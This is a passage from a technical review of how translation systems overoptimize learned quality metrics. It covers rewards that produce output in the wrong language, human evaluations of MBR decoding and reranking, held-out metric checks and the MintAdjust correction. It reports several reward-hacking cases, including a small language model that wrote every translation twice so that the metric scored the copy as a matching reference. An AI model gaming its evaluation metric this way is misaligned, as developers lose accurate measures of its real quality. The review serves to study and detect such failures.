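The researchers attribute BARTScore's failure to the type of metric. A metric that scores text by its probability should favor text that is easy to generate, such as repetition. The evidence for this explanation is better. BARTScore training collapsed in five of the six directions, though the researchers don't explain the exception, Finnish to English. UvA-MT, which also relies on token probabilities, gave repetitive nonsense a high score in WMT's 2025 tests. The type of metric can't explain BLEURT's failure, however, because COMET and UniTE are also networks trained to predict human ratings. Access to the source isn't the decisive difference either, since one version of UniTE used only the reference and still didn't collapse.

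### Rewards that don't specify the language

A QE metric has no reference to show what language the translation should be in. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on three such metrics. In each round, the model translated 1,024 source sentences eight times each, and the team fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring translation of every sentence.

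COMET-QE-DA, a reference-free version of COMET trained on Direct Assessment ratings, gave a reward of 2.84 to the correct English translation of a Chinese sentence introducing the rules for drinking a brand of whisky. It gave 4.58 to a German translation and 5.60 to an English one that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone.

The team trained two models, NLLB and the general-purpose language model LLaMA-2, on high-resource and low-resource languages. With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, BLEURT fell in three of the four settings while the reward rose, though in two of them it had first improved. The worst case was NLLB on the low-resource languages:

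| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |

He and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that many were in the wrong language. The average COMET score still rose from 71.2 to 73.6, while average BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4. The team treats this as evidence that COMET can also be overoptimized, probably because it resembles the QE metric used as the reward. However, COMET fell in two of the three translation directions that failed, which the average hid because of a 16.5-point rise from Czech into Ukrainian.

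NLLB's average BLEURT also fell with the other two QE metrics, to 51.9 with COMET-QE-MQM and 39.4 with UniTE. The starting model and the languages seem to matter as well. LLaMA-2, trained on the same low-resource languages with COMET-QE-DA, improved from 58.6 to 69.6 on BLEURT. But the team trained NLLB for 20 rounds and LLaMA-2 for 10, and used a learning rate ten times higher for NLLB, so the difference may partly reflect more optimization. On the high-resource languages, NLLB's average BLEURT rose slightly, from 61.2 to 61.7.

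### Copies, paraphrases and self-written references

Newer metrics have the same weakness. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train LLaMAX, a multilingual language model, with a source-only version of MetricX-24 as the reward. They selected 1,016 translation directions in which a model scored between 1 and 20 BLEU, so it handled most of them badly.

With this reward alone, the share of output in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. A multilingual version of BLEU fell from 15.7 to 1.5 for translation out of the main test languages. Average output length fell from 83 tokens to 40, while the references averaged 62. The shorter output suggests omissions, but switching to languages that need fewer tokens could explain part of the drop.

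Liu and colleagues give examples of bad outputs that score well on MetricX. In one, the model was supposed to translate an English sentence about the founding of the doorbell company Ring into Chinese. An English paraphrase received an error score of 0.66 on MetricX's scale from 0 (best) to 25, and a Japanese translation received 3.59. A Chinese version received 3.70 even though it invented a claim that the company's main business was attracting customers with doorbells. The team also reports that an exact copy of the source can get a perfect score. xCOMET also gave a high score, 97.9 out of 100, to a Korean translation when the request was for Chinese.

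MetricX-24 and xCOMET can score a translation with or without a reference, and they receive all the texts joined into one input. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to exploit this format by writing every translation twice. According to the team, the metric treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. Larger models didn't do this, and the team doesn't establish why.

These failures are plausible in low-resource directions because a model that writes poor Swahili and good English may get a higher reward for writing English than for attempting Swahili. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they didn't use the QE reward to train a model on high-resource directions alone. The contrast between NLLB's two sets of languages is better evidence that low-resource training is riskier, but it comes from only eight directions.

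### Metric type, language and length of training

| Study | Reward | Amount of training | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* | BLEURT, with a reference | More than two passes over 4.3 million sentence pairs | The same German text for many sources |
| He and colleagues | COMET-QE-DA, source only | Up to 20 rounds of 1,024 sentences | Wrong language |
| Liu and colleagues | MetricX-24, source only | 254,000 source sentences | Wrong language |

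The two source-only rewards led to the same main failure, output in the wrong language, although the metrics, models and training algorithms all differed. A multilingual model already has some probability of answering in the wrong language, so training doesn't have to change it much to cause this failure. The hotel review that BLEURT rewarded is much stranger text, and the English–German model reached its highest BLEURT score only after 5,750 training steps. NLLB failed after seeing at most about 20,000 source sentences, a tiny fraction of the data in the BLEURT run. The learning rates and algorithms differ too much for an exact comparison, but a reference probably makes a reward harder to exploit.

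More training doesn't always cause collapse. In German-to-English translation, the BLEURT score peaked after only 100 steps, presumably because the model didn't learn a way to raise it further. A score that keeps rising for thousands of steps could mean that the model is really improving or that it has started to exploit a fault in the metric, so the length of the run alone is weak evidence of either.

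### Early signs of collapse

The most general warning sign is a growing gap between metrics. When Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained only on a COMET-type metric in *Translation with Thought*, its score stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly. They attribute this to vague paraphrases and copied source words, but their evidence is a training curve rather than a count of those errors. A moderate fall in BLEU, as with Feng and colleagues' COMETKiwi reward, could reflect either freer wording or worse translation, but a fall to nearly zero is much harder to attribute to freer wording.

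Repetition is another sign, which *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* measures by the entropy of the output sentences. Entropy is highest when every sentence is different, and for 3,003 sentences the maximum is 11.55 bits. The human references reached that maximum, while the BLEURT-trained model's output had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to using about 96 sentences equally often. Entropy wouldn't reveal a model that copies its sources or answers in the wrong language, because those outputs still differ from one another.

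Developers can detect such failures by counting outputs in the wrong language or of implausible length, separately for each translation direction. He et al. later used these checks to penalize bad outputs during training, and the reward then rose much more slowly, so an unusually fast rise may be a warning. In their runs without the penalty, these errors sometimes stayed rare through the early and middle stages of training and then surged, so a single check halfway through might have found nothing wrong. Language detectors are unreliable for the rarest languages, however, and neither check catches a fluent hallucination of normal length.

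## Whether human raters confirm the gains

Most metric-optimized output looks like ordinary translation, unlike a repeated hotel review, which is obviously a bad translation without any human evaluation. The most direct way to check whether a metric gain is real is to have people rate the optimized output alongside a baseline. Several teams have done this since 2016, with conflicting results.

### Reinforcement learning on BLEU

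*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a neural model for Google's translation service. The team trained it on human translations, then refined it by reinforcement learning to raise its BLEU score. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the team used a close substitute as the reward. This is the number of sequences of one to four tokens that the output shares with the reference, divided by the total number of such sequences in whichever of the two has more.

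This refinement raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16 on English-to-French translation. Bilingual raters then saw the competing translations of 500 examples side by side and scored them from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The average rating was 4.46 before the refinement and 4.44 after.

The team suggests that ratings may not have risen with BLEU because the sample was too small, the BLEU gain was too small for people to notice, or BLEU does not match quality as people perceive it. The same evaluation can be used to estimate how large a gain in ratings to expect. The unrefined neural model scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points above an older phrase-based system, which had a BLEU score of 37.0 and an average rating of 3.87. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU should have added about 0.14 to the rating. This estimate is crude because phrase-based and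 neural systems make different kinds of errors. Also, 500 examples may not be enough to detect a difference of that size. The team still doubted the method enough to leave reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

### Decoding with BLEURT

In early human evaluations, translations chosen with learned metrics did better than those from beam search. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), Freitag, Grangier and colleagues sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence in WMT's 2021 news test and chose among them by MBR decoding with BLEURT. Professional translators then marked the errors under MQM. In 2023, Freitag and colleagues ran a similar comparison, again with beam search as the baseline, using larger models, 1,024 samples and epsilon sampling.

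| Year | Direction | BLEURT, beam search → MBR | MQM error score, beam search → MBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | English–German | 71.6 → 79.0 | 2.03 → 1.66 |
| 2021 | German–English | 75.2 → 78.2 | 0.35 → 0.27 |
| 2023 | English–German | 74.4 → 78.6 | 1.36 → 1.04 |
| 2023 | German–English | 74.5 → 76.1 | 1.43 → 1.07 |
| 2023 | English–Chinese | 61.9 → 67.2 | 4.77 → 3.61 |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 65.8 → 70.2 | 3.61 → 3.02 |

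The error scores fell by 16% to 25%, and all the differences are statistically significant except the one for German–English in 2021. According to Kovacs and colleagues, *Quality-Aware Translation Models* also found that raters preferred MBR or QE output to greedy decoding.

The choice of metric mattered a lot. In the 2021 English–German experiment, Freitag and colleagues tried other utility metrics on samples from the same model. MBR decoding with chrF raised the chrF score from 62.5 to 64.1, but the MQM error score rose from 2.03 to 2.14. With YiSi, a metric that compares word vectors and isn't trained on human ratings, the YiSi score rose from 85.3 to 86.0, but the error score rose to 2.45. MBR decoding with sentence-level BLEU did slightly better than beam search, with an error score of 1.86.

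### Higher BLEURT, more errors

The 2023 ratings also show where the gains from BLEURT begin to reverse. Freitag and colleagues had translators rate MBR output from six sampling settings, all with BLEURT as the utility metric. These are the English–Chinese results, in order of error score:

| Decoding | BLEURT | MQM error score |
|---|---|---|
| MBR, epsilon sampling, temperature 1 | 67.2 | 3.61 |
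| MBR, top-k sampling, 10 tokens | 67.8 | 3.97 |
| MBR, nucleus sampling, temperature 1.5 | 68.6 | 4.09 |
| MBR, top-k sampling, 50 tokens | 68.5 | 4.10 |
| MBR, ancestral sampling | 68.5 | 4.12 |
| MBR, epsilon sampling, temperature 2 | 68.9 | 4.40 |
| Beam search | 61.9 | 4.77 |

Moving from beam search to the first MBR setting improves both columns. But among the six MBR settings, a higher BLEURT score almost always comes with more errors, and a developer who used BLEURT to choose among them would pick the one that raters scored worst. The pattern also holds from English into German, but it is much weaker in the two directions into English.

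This looks like overoptimization in the strict sense, where the score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. But the settings also differ in how many bad candidates are in the pool, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of optimization pressure. Even the worst MBR setting beat beam search in all four directions, so overoptimization removed only part of the gain in human ratings.

### Poor candidates and QE reranking

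The early studies also contain clear failures. Freitag and colleagues repeated their English–German experiment with a translation model about a quarter the size. This time, professional translators gave each sentence a single rating from 0 to 6. MBR decoding raised the average rating from 4.47 to 4.67 with the original model but lowered it from 4.31 to 3.55 with the smaller one, even though the smaller model's BLEURT score rose from 69.7 to 70.5. The smaller model's samples were apparently too poor to serve as candidates and pseudo-references.

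QE reranking failed even with the larger model's samples. Two versions of COMET-QE picked translations that the translators rated 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source. MBR decoding with BLEURT did well on samples from the same model, which is consistent with MBR protecting against isolated bad candidates.

In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, where COMET-QE reranking lowered the human rating in all four tests, MBR decoding with COMET had mixed results. The raters used a scale from 1 to 5:

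| Translation model | COMET, beam search → MBR | Human rating, beam search → MBR |
|---|---|---|
| Large, English–German | 0.580 → 0.636 | 4.28 → 4.27 |
| Large, English–Russian | 0.536 → 0.624 | 3.62 → 3.66 |
| Small, English–German | 0.303 → 0.448 | 3.68 → 3.79 |
| Small, English–French | 0.481 → 0.613 | 3.92 → 4.05 |

Only the two gains for small models are statistically significant. These models supplied candidates from beam search, whereas the small model that failed in the BLEURT experiment supplied unrestricted random samples. The results are compatible because a weak model can benefit from a metric if its candidates are decent.

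Annotators also marked errors in the large models' output under a version of MQM. From English into German, MBR decoding increased the number of major errors from the baseline's 139 to 161, and COMET-QE reranking increased it to 204. From English into Russian, MBR decoding reduced major errors from 239 to 182 and critical errors from 49 to 40, while reranking increased critical errors to 80. Both methods raised COMET scores above the baseline in both language pairs, so a higher COMET score was a poor predictor of the errors annotators found.

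### No general gain with a large language model

Kovacs and colleagues ran a larger test with a newer kind of system, Google's language model Gemini 1.0 Pro. They used epsilon sampling to generate 128 translations of each sentence, and compared single-metric decoding with greedy decoding. The human evaluation covered translation from English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and from Chinese into English. Raters used MQM to mark errors in translations of 400 source segments for each language pair.

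The automatic scores improved greatly. Over 14 language pairs, including the six that people rated, MBR decoding with MetricX lowered the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.656. It also raised the score from xCOMET-XXL, the largest version of xCOMET, from 82.3 to 85.5. But the raters found no general improvement over greedy decoding from any single metric, and in four cases they found the output significantly worse:

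- MBR decoding with MetricX from Chinese into English
- QE reranking with MetricX-QE from English into Malayalam
- MBR decoding with IndicCOMET, a version of COMET for Indian languages, from English into Malayalam
- QE reranking with AfriCOMET-QE, a version for African languages, from English into Swahili

Counting each language pair separately, the team compared single metrics with greedy decoding about two dozen times. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about one of those comparisons significant, and it could favor either side. Four significant losses are therefore hard to dismiss as bad luck. (Decoding with some combinations of metrics did beat greedy decoding.)

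In one of the Chinese texts, a customer phones a seller to ask whether an order has shipped. The seller answers "not yet" and says it can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding translated this correctly, with one minor fluency error. MBR decoding with either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL chose a version in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". The rater gave this version 10 error points for accuracy and 1 for fluency, but MetricX gave it a much lower (better) error score than the greedy translation, 0.26 versus 0.66.

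The invented detail makes the sentence more complete and natural on its own, which fits the team's broader finding. They report that single-metric decoding generally improved fluency in the high-resource language pairs, but made accuracy worse in most pairs. Their breakdown by type of text shows both changes for MBR decoding with MetricX (lower is better):

| Text | Total, greedy → MetricX | Accuracy errors | Fluency errors |
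|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 1.95 → 3.47 | 0.65 → 1.63 | 0.38 → 1.33 |
| English–German user reviews | 3.66 → 3.30 | 2.32 → 0.89 | 0.57 → 0.37 |
| English–German Mastodon posts | 1.29 → 1.17 | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.15 → 0.17 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 → 3.37 | 1.77 → 2.44 | 1.21 → 0.48 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 → 3.90 | 3.03 → 3.21 | 0.29 → 0.42 |
| Chinese–English user reviews | 2.28 → 2.93 | 1.23 → 2.36 | 0.51 → 0.22 |
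| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 → 2.60 | 1.38 → 2.19 | 0.20 → 0.29 |

(The totals also include errors of style, terminology and local conventions.) Accuracy got worse in six of the seven rows and fluency improved in three, so the loss of accuracy is more consistent than the gain in fluency, at least for MetricX.

### Which explanations fit

Kovacs and colleagues first suspected that the type of text was the cause, but they rejected this explanation. Their test sets included speech transcripts and social media posts, which are rare in the data used to train metrics. If that were the cause, MetricX should have done best on news. From English into German, it did worst on news and slightly better than greedy decoding on everything else. The researchers found no clear effect of text type for the other metrics either.

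Noisy ratings could explain some of the missing gains. Only one person rated each translation, although the same person rated every version of a given segment, so a harsh rater would have been equally harsh on the baseline. If the difference in error score between two translations of a segment has a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the average difference over 400 segments is 0.2. A true gain of 0.3, about the size found for English–German in 2023, would then usually not reach significance. But pooling all six language pairs would reduce the standard error to about 0.08, and a gain of 0.3 should be easy to detect. Noise also can't easily explain the significant losses.

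Context is another possible explanation, because the raters of the German and Chinese texts saw whole documents, while the metrics scored each segment alone. In the example, the customer's question in the preceding sentence shows what "not yet" refers to. However, three of the four significant losses were on Malayalam and Swahili, where the raters also saw each segment alone.

A fourth explanation is that Kovacs and colleagues rated the wrong metrics. The clearest early successes used BLEURT, which was not among the metrics in their human evaluation. They tried to estimate how other metrics would have done by correlating each metric's scores with the MQM ratings they had collected. The table gives Kendall's tau, with pseudo-references in place of human ones where the metric needs a reference:

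| Metric | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Hindi | English–Malayalam | English–Hausa | English–Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 0.089 | 0.289 | 0.097 | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.211 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.046 | 0.291 | 0.065 | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.166 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.111 | 0.275 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.125 | 0.212 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.134 | 0.336 | 0.093 | 0.168 | 0.137 | 0.201 |
| BLEURT | 0.134 | 0.271 | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.119 | 0.187 |
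| Sentence-level BLEU | 0.058 | 0.155 | 0.058 | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.121 |

BLEURT is ahead of MetricX in three language pairs and behind it in the other three. The team concludes that another single metric probably wouldn't have done much better. The comparison is only approximate, because the ratings cover the few translations that the tested systems chose, not all 128 candidates.

The correlations are also very low. If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.089 means that MetricX ordered 54% of English–German pairs correctly, against 50% for guessing. For normally distributed scores, that tau corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.14. In the best-of-$n$ model, choosing among 128 candidates would raise quality by about 0.36 standard deviations over a random sample. If greedy decoding is even modestly better than random sampling, that could cancel the gain.

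The model explains the Chinese–English result less well. It predicts an improvement of 1.1 standard deviations from a tau of 0.289, but selecting translations with MetricX significantly lowered quality. Part of the correlation may arise because raters and metrics both tend to score difficult sentences lower, which doesn't help a system choose between two translations of the same sentence. The metric may also miss some kind of error that matters more in the selected translations than the average correlation suggests.

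Kovacs and colleagues favor a different explanation, that translation models have improved. Raters in their study gave greedy Gemini output better scores than the professional reference translations in all six language pairs, though Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that the references may be poor. In the 2021 English–German evaluation, by contrast, a human translation had an error score of 0.39 and beam search had 2.03. They suggest that earlier gains came mostly from better fluency and style, which language models now provide without a metric, so that only the harm from the metric's errors remains.

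The error counts from 2021 support part of this account. In the four categories where Freitag and colleagues report a clear English–German improvement, MBR decoding with BLEURT reduced the number of major errors from 305 to 209. Of the 96 errors it avoided, 53 were terms that didn't suit the context, 20 were awkward style, and only 23 were mistranslations or omissions. Still, accuracy improved in 2021, whereas it usually got worse with Gemini, and the loss of an easy gain in fluency can't explain that reversal by itself. A likely reason is that greedy decoding had become accurate enough that choosing a more polished alternative introduced errors more often than it removed them.

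Kovacs and colleagues also point out that MetricX doesn't use the source when comparing a candidate with pseudo-references, so MBR decoding can favor a fluent hallucination that many samples share. This may be part of the cause, but selecting translations with xCOMET-XXL, which does use the source, gave the same "in stock" translation. Selecting with MetricX-QE, which compares candidates only with the source, was also significantly worse than greedy decoding for translation into Malayalam.

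### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

If stronger models are the reason, the human gain should fall with model size. Tan and colleagues provide a partial test in their study of reranking with CometKiwi, which dates from September 2025. Four bilingual annotators used the ESA protocol to rate 50 English–Japanese segments from each of five Qwen2.5 models:

| Parameters | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Human gain |
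|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Reranking helped at every model size, but the gain was much smaller for the larger models, as the explanation predicts. Some of the decline in gains could be a ceiling effect, because the largest models already scored close to the human reference's 73.5.

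The baseline here is much easier to beat than in the studies where QE reranking with COMET-QE and MetricX-QE failed, so these results don't necessarily contradict those failures. Tan and colleagues compared the chosen translation with one random sample, drawn at temperature 1, rather than with greedy decoding. In the best-of-$n$ model, their figures measure $r\,e(n)$, the improvement over the pool average, without subtracting greedy decoding's advantage $g$. If greedy output from the 72-billion-parameter model is about 5 points better than a typical sample, reranking brings no gain over greedy decoding in human ratings. The human evaluation was also small. The 7-billion-parameter model's single translations got a slightly lower average than those of the 3-billion-parameter model, which suggests that differences of a few points are unreliable.

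The annotators rated only the Japanese output, which the models handle reasonably well, and not the Icelandic, where reranking often selected text mixed with Chinese. The study therefore confirms that CometKiwi can find better translations in a pool of ordinary samples for one high-resource language pair, but it doesn't show that reranking would help a developer who already uses greedy decoding.

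There is less human evidence on training with learned metrics than on decoding with them. In the 2026 study by Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, translators confirmed a small gain from PPO on xCOMET but not from CPO. The study's baseline was the ordinary output of a fine-tuned model, a stricter comparison than a random sample. Human raters have not yet checked the much larger metric gains from GRPO.

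## Evaluating with a metric that was not optimized

Many researchers check a metric-tuned system with a held-out metric, one they did not use for decoding or training, instead of paying for human ratings. If MBR decoding with COMET also raises the BLEURT score, the improvement looks real. The reliability of this check depends mainly on whether the two metrics make the same mistakes.

### The case for a held-out metric

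The argument rests on two assumptions. First, the held-out metric was not used to choose the translations, so selection could not directly favor its errors. Second, among translations of equal quality, its errors are independent of the optimized metric's errors. If both are true, selection can raise the held-out score only by raising quality.

The best-of-$n$ model gives an idea of what happens when the errors are not independent. Let $r_1$ be the optimized metric's correlation with quality, $r_2$ the held-out metric's, and $c$ the correlation between their errors. Choosing the best of $n$ candidates on the optimized metric raises the held-out score by an average of

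$$\Big(r_1 r_2 + c\,\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}\Big)\,e(n)$$

standard deviations, where the part that contains $c$ comes from shared error. Suppose both correlations with quality are 0.3 and there are 128 candidates. Quality then rises by 0.8 standard deviations, whatever $c$ is. The held-out score rises by 0.2 if the errors are independent and by 1.4 if $c$ is 0.5. Even if the optimized metric had no correlation with quality at all, a $c$ of 0.5 would still raise the held-out score by 1.2.

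Researchers may also use the held-out metric to select a model. A team that tries ten reward settings and publishes the one with the best BLEURT score has lightly optimized BLEURT too.

### Why learned metrics share errors

Many learned metrics start from the same few pretrained language models. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* found the most similar scores between COMET and UniTE, which both use XLM-RoBERTa, and between BLEURT and BERTScore, which both use BERT. BERTScore isn't trained on human ratings, so its similarity to BLEURT can't come from shared rating data. Training an English–German model on COMET raised its COMET score by 13%, its two UniTE scores by 10% and 11%, and its BLEURT score by less than 2%.

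A held-out metric can still detect some failures when it shares a language model with the optimized metric. When a translation model trained to maximize BLEURT collapsed into producing hotel reviews, its BERTScore fell below zero. Held-out metrics are good at catching this kind of collapse, but less reliable for errors in text that otherwise looks like a normal translation.

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured how closely metrics agree on translations of the same English sentence into Chinese. COMET and BLEURT had an average correlation of 0.75. If their errors were independent, both would have to correlate with quality at about 0.87 to produce that figure. The Gemini ratings collected by Kovacs and colleagues suggest a far lower correlation with quality for every learned metric, even allowing for noise in the ratings.

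Some of the agreement comes from using the same human reference. chrF isn't a trained metric, yet its correlation with COMET was 0.67, while the version of xCOMET that doesn't use a reference had a correlation with COMET of only 0.24. MBR decoding has no access to the human reference, so it can't exploit errors that depend on that reference. The 0.75 correlation therefore probably overstates how much of a COMET-driven error would carry over to BLEURT.

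### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues use the term metric interference for building and evaluating a system with the same or related metrics. In ordinary evaluation, the estimated quality is

$$\hat q = \mathcal{M}(x,\, h(x),\, r)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the metric, $x$ the source, $h(x)$ the system's output and $r$ the reference. Under interference, the output depends on a metric $\mathcal{M}'$ as well:

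$$\hat q = \mathcal{M}(x,\, h(x;\mathcal{M}'),\, r)$$

The evaluation metric $\mathcal{M}'$ is either $\mathcal{M}$ itself or a metric that correlates with it for reasons other than quality. Interference is direct if $\mathcal{M}$ is used to choose among finished outputs, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect if $\mathcal{M}$ has influenced the model's weights $\theta$, through the choice of training data or tuning, so that the output is $h(x;\theta(\mathcal{M}))$. The definition deliberately includes related metrics, so evaluating with a different metric doesn't necessarily avoid interference.

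To study direct interference, the team used a 7-billion-parameter version of the translation model Tower. They sampled 20 candidates per sentence and compared MBR decoding with greedy decoding. These are the English–Chinese results (for MetricX, lower is better):

| Decoding | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
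| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

A researcher who decoded with COMET would report an improvement if the held-out metric were CometKiwi, but a slight decline if it were BLEURT. BLEURT fell in only one of the four language directions and rose in the other three, and the decline vanished when the team used 50 candidates or a 70-billion-parameter model. chrF fell in all four directions.

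The choice of held-out metric also affects which utility metric appears best. CometKiwi gave higher scores to COMET's selections than to BLEURT's in all four directions. MetricX, which comes from Google like BLEURT, gave higher scores to BLEURT's selections in three directions and equal scores in the fourth. These differences are small, but many of the gains that papers report are also small.

The team then compared changes in COMET and chrF on single segments. As a comparison, they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with the 70-billion-parameter one, an improvement that no metric had selected. The two metrics changed in the same direction on more than 70% of segments. With MBR decoding on COMET, this fell to about 63%, and about 33% of segments had a higher COMET score but a lower chrF score. System-level disagreement therefore came from a minority of segments. Not all of that 33% is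 due to interference, since the metrics also disagreed on many segments when the model size changed.

Decoding with BLEURT caused a similar but smaller shift in COMET scores. Pombal and colleagues found a similar shift in COMET scores relative to human ratings in WMT's 2024 data. There they had to compare a COMET-decoded system with GPT-4, which differs from it in many other ways, so this evidence is less conclusive.

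LLM judges showed the same pattern in Chinese-to-English translation. Decoding with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 on a five-point scale, but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Decoding with either Prometheus 2 or a second judge, InstructScore, also slightly improved the other judge's score. Checking one LLM judge with another may therefore have the same weakness as checking one learned metric with another.

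### Weaker effects from filtering data

To test indirect interference, the team trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They chose the pairs either at random or by taking those that CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX scored highest without a reference. From English into Chinese, each of the three models trained on filtered data scored best on the metric used to filter its data. But filtering improved scores on nearly all the metrics, and filtering with CometKiwi improved scores on every metric, including chrF and BLEU, in all four translation directions.

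Pombal and colleagues write that the other three directions support similar conclusions, but their tables show a weaker effect there. In all three, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection beat the other two models even on the metrics used to select those models' training data. From English into German, for example, it scored 69.7 on the reference-free version of xCOMET, compared with 63.0 for the model trained on xCOMET's own selection. Choosing good training data seems to matter more here than matching the evaluation metric, probably because the metric only scores existing translations of other sentences and so influences any particular output much less precisely than in MBR decoding.

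### Converting a score difference into human preference

COMET rose by 1.16 points in the English–Chinese experiment. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) provides a table for judging whether people would notice a difference of that size. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues collected 6,530 pairs of systems that people had rated. For each score difference on a metric, they took the 300 pairs with the closest differences and counted how often raters preferred the system with the better score. On a smooth curve fitted to the results, a COMET difference of 0.94 corresponds to 90% agreement between the metric and the raters, and one of 1.53 to 95%.

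The team's method gives contradictory predictions for the English–Chinese results. COMET's gain implies a probability above 90% that raters would favor MBR decoding, while chrF's loss of 3.48 points implies a probability above 90% that they would favor greedy decoding. Kocmi and colleagues warn that their chrF figures don't transfer well to Chinese, but the English–German predictions also conflict, though less sharply. COMET's gain there again implies a probability above 90% that raters would favor MBR decoding, and chrF's loss implies a probability of almost 75% that they would favor greedy decoding.

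The table fails because its percentages are frequencies among the pairs in that dataset, most of which presumably arose from ordinary development. By Goodhart's law, those frequencies need not hold for a system that scores higher on COMET because it used COMET to choose its output. Kocmi and colleagues' own results show that the origin of a difference matters. A two-point lead in BLEU agreed with raters about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. Kocmi and colleagues also say that their percentages won't hold in every setting.

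Significance tests don't correct for a metric's bias. Kocmi and colleagues show that a larger test set lowers the p-value while the score difference stays about the same, so a difference caused by consistent bias will become statistically significant if the test set is large enough.

Metrics can also misrank closely matched systems when none of them was optimized for the metric. Mathur and colleagues found that BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings across the German–English systems that raters had ranked second to fifth at WMT 2019, but had a correlation of −1 across the top four. These correlations are mostly chance because the systems are so few and so similar in quality. A comparison between a baseline and its tuned version involves only two systems, so chance can affect it too.

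### Correcting the score with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which estimates what COMET would have scored a translation if it hadn't helped choose it:

1. Take translations that no metric selected, such as Tower's greedy output.
2. Score each of them with COMET and with chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four scores.
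4. Apply it to every system's translations and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

The method needs no human ratings, and it removes a COMET gain that appears in none of the other four metrics. But its prediction depends only on those four scores, so it is a combination of held-out metrics on COMET's scale and can't remove a gain that comes from errors all the metrics share.

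The team tested it on 11 language pairs from WMT 2024, using every comparison between another system and a version of Tower that used MBR decoding with COMET. For each pair of systems they computed

$$1 - |p^h - p^m|$$

where $p^h$ and $p^m$ are the p-values for the hypothesis that one system is better, according to the raters and the metric. The result is 1 if both rank the systems in the same order with the same confidence. Averages over all the language pairs were as follows, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the strong competitors:

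| Evaluation | All competitors | Strong competitors |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction improved accuracy by 0.0001 against all competitors and by 0.007 against the strong ones. In six of the 11 language pairs, its accuracy against strong competitors was identical to COMET's to four decimal places, which suggests it still ranked Tower above them with the same near-certainty. For individual language pairs, accuracy against all competitors rose from 0.548 to 0.602 for English–Japanese but fell from 0.814 to 0.715 for English–Ukrainian.

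Other versions did better. The best was trained on the output of all the other systems and used only reference-based metrics, which raised accuracy over all competitors to 0.866. But the team compared 18 versions on the same data, so some of the best one's advantage could be luck. The test also included only one system with interference, which isn't enough to establish how well any version would work on another.

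The uncorrected COMET score may be the more important result. Although COMET had been used to select Tower's translations, it ranked Tower slightly more accurately than CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX did. Switching to any of those three learned metrics would not have improved Tower's ranking in this test.

### Lexical metrics and combinations

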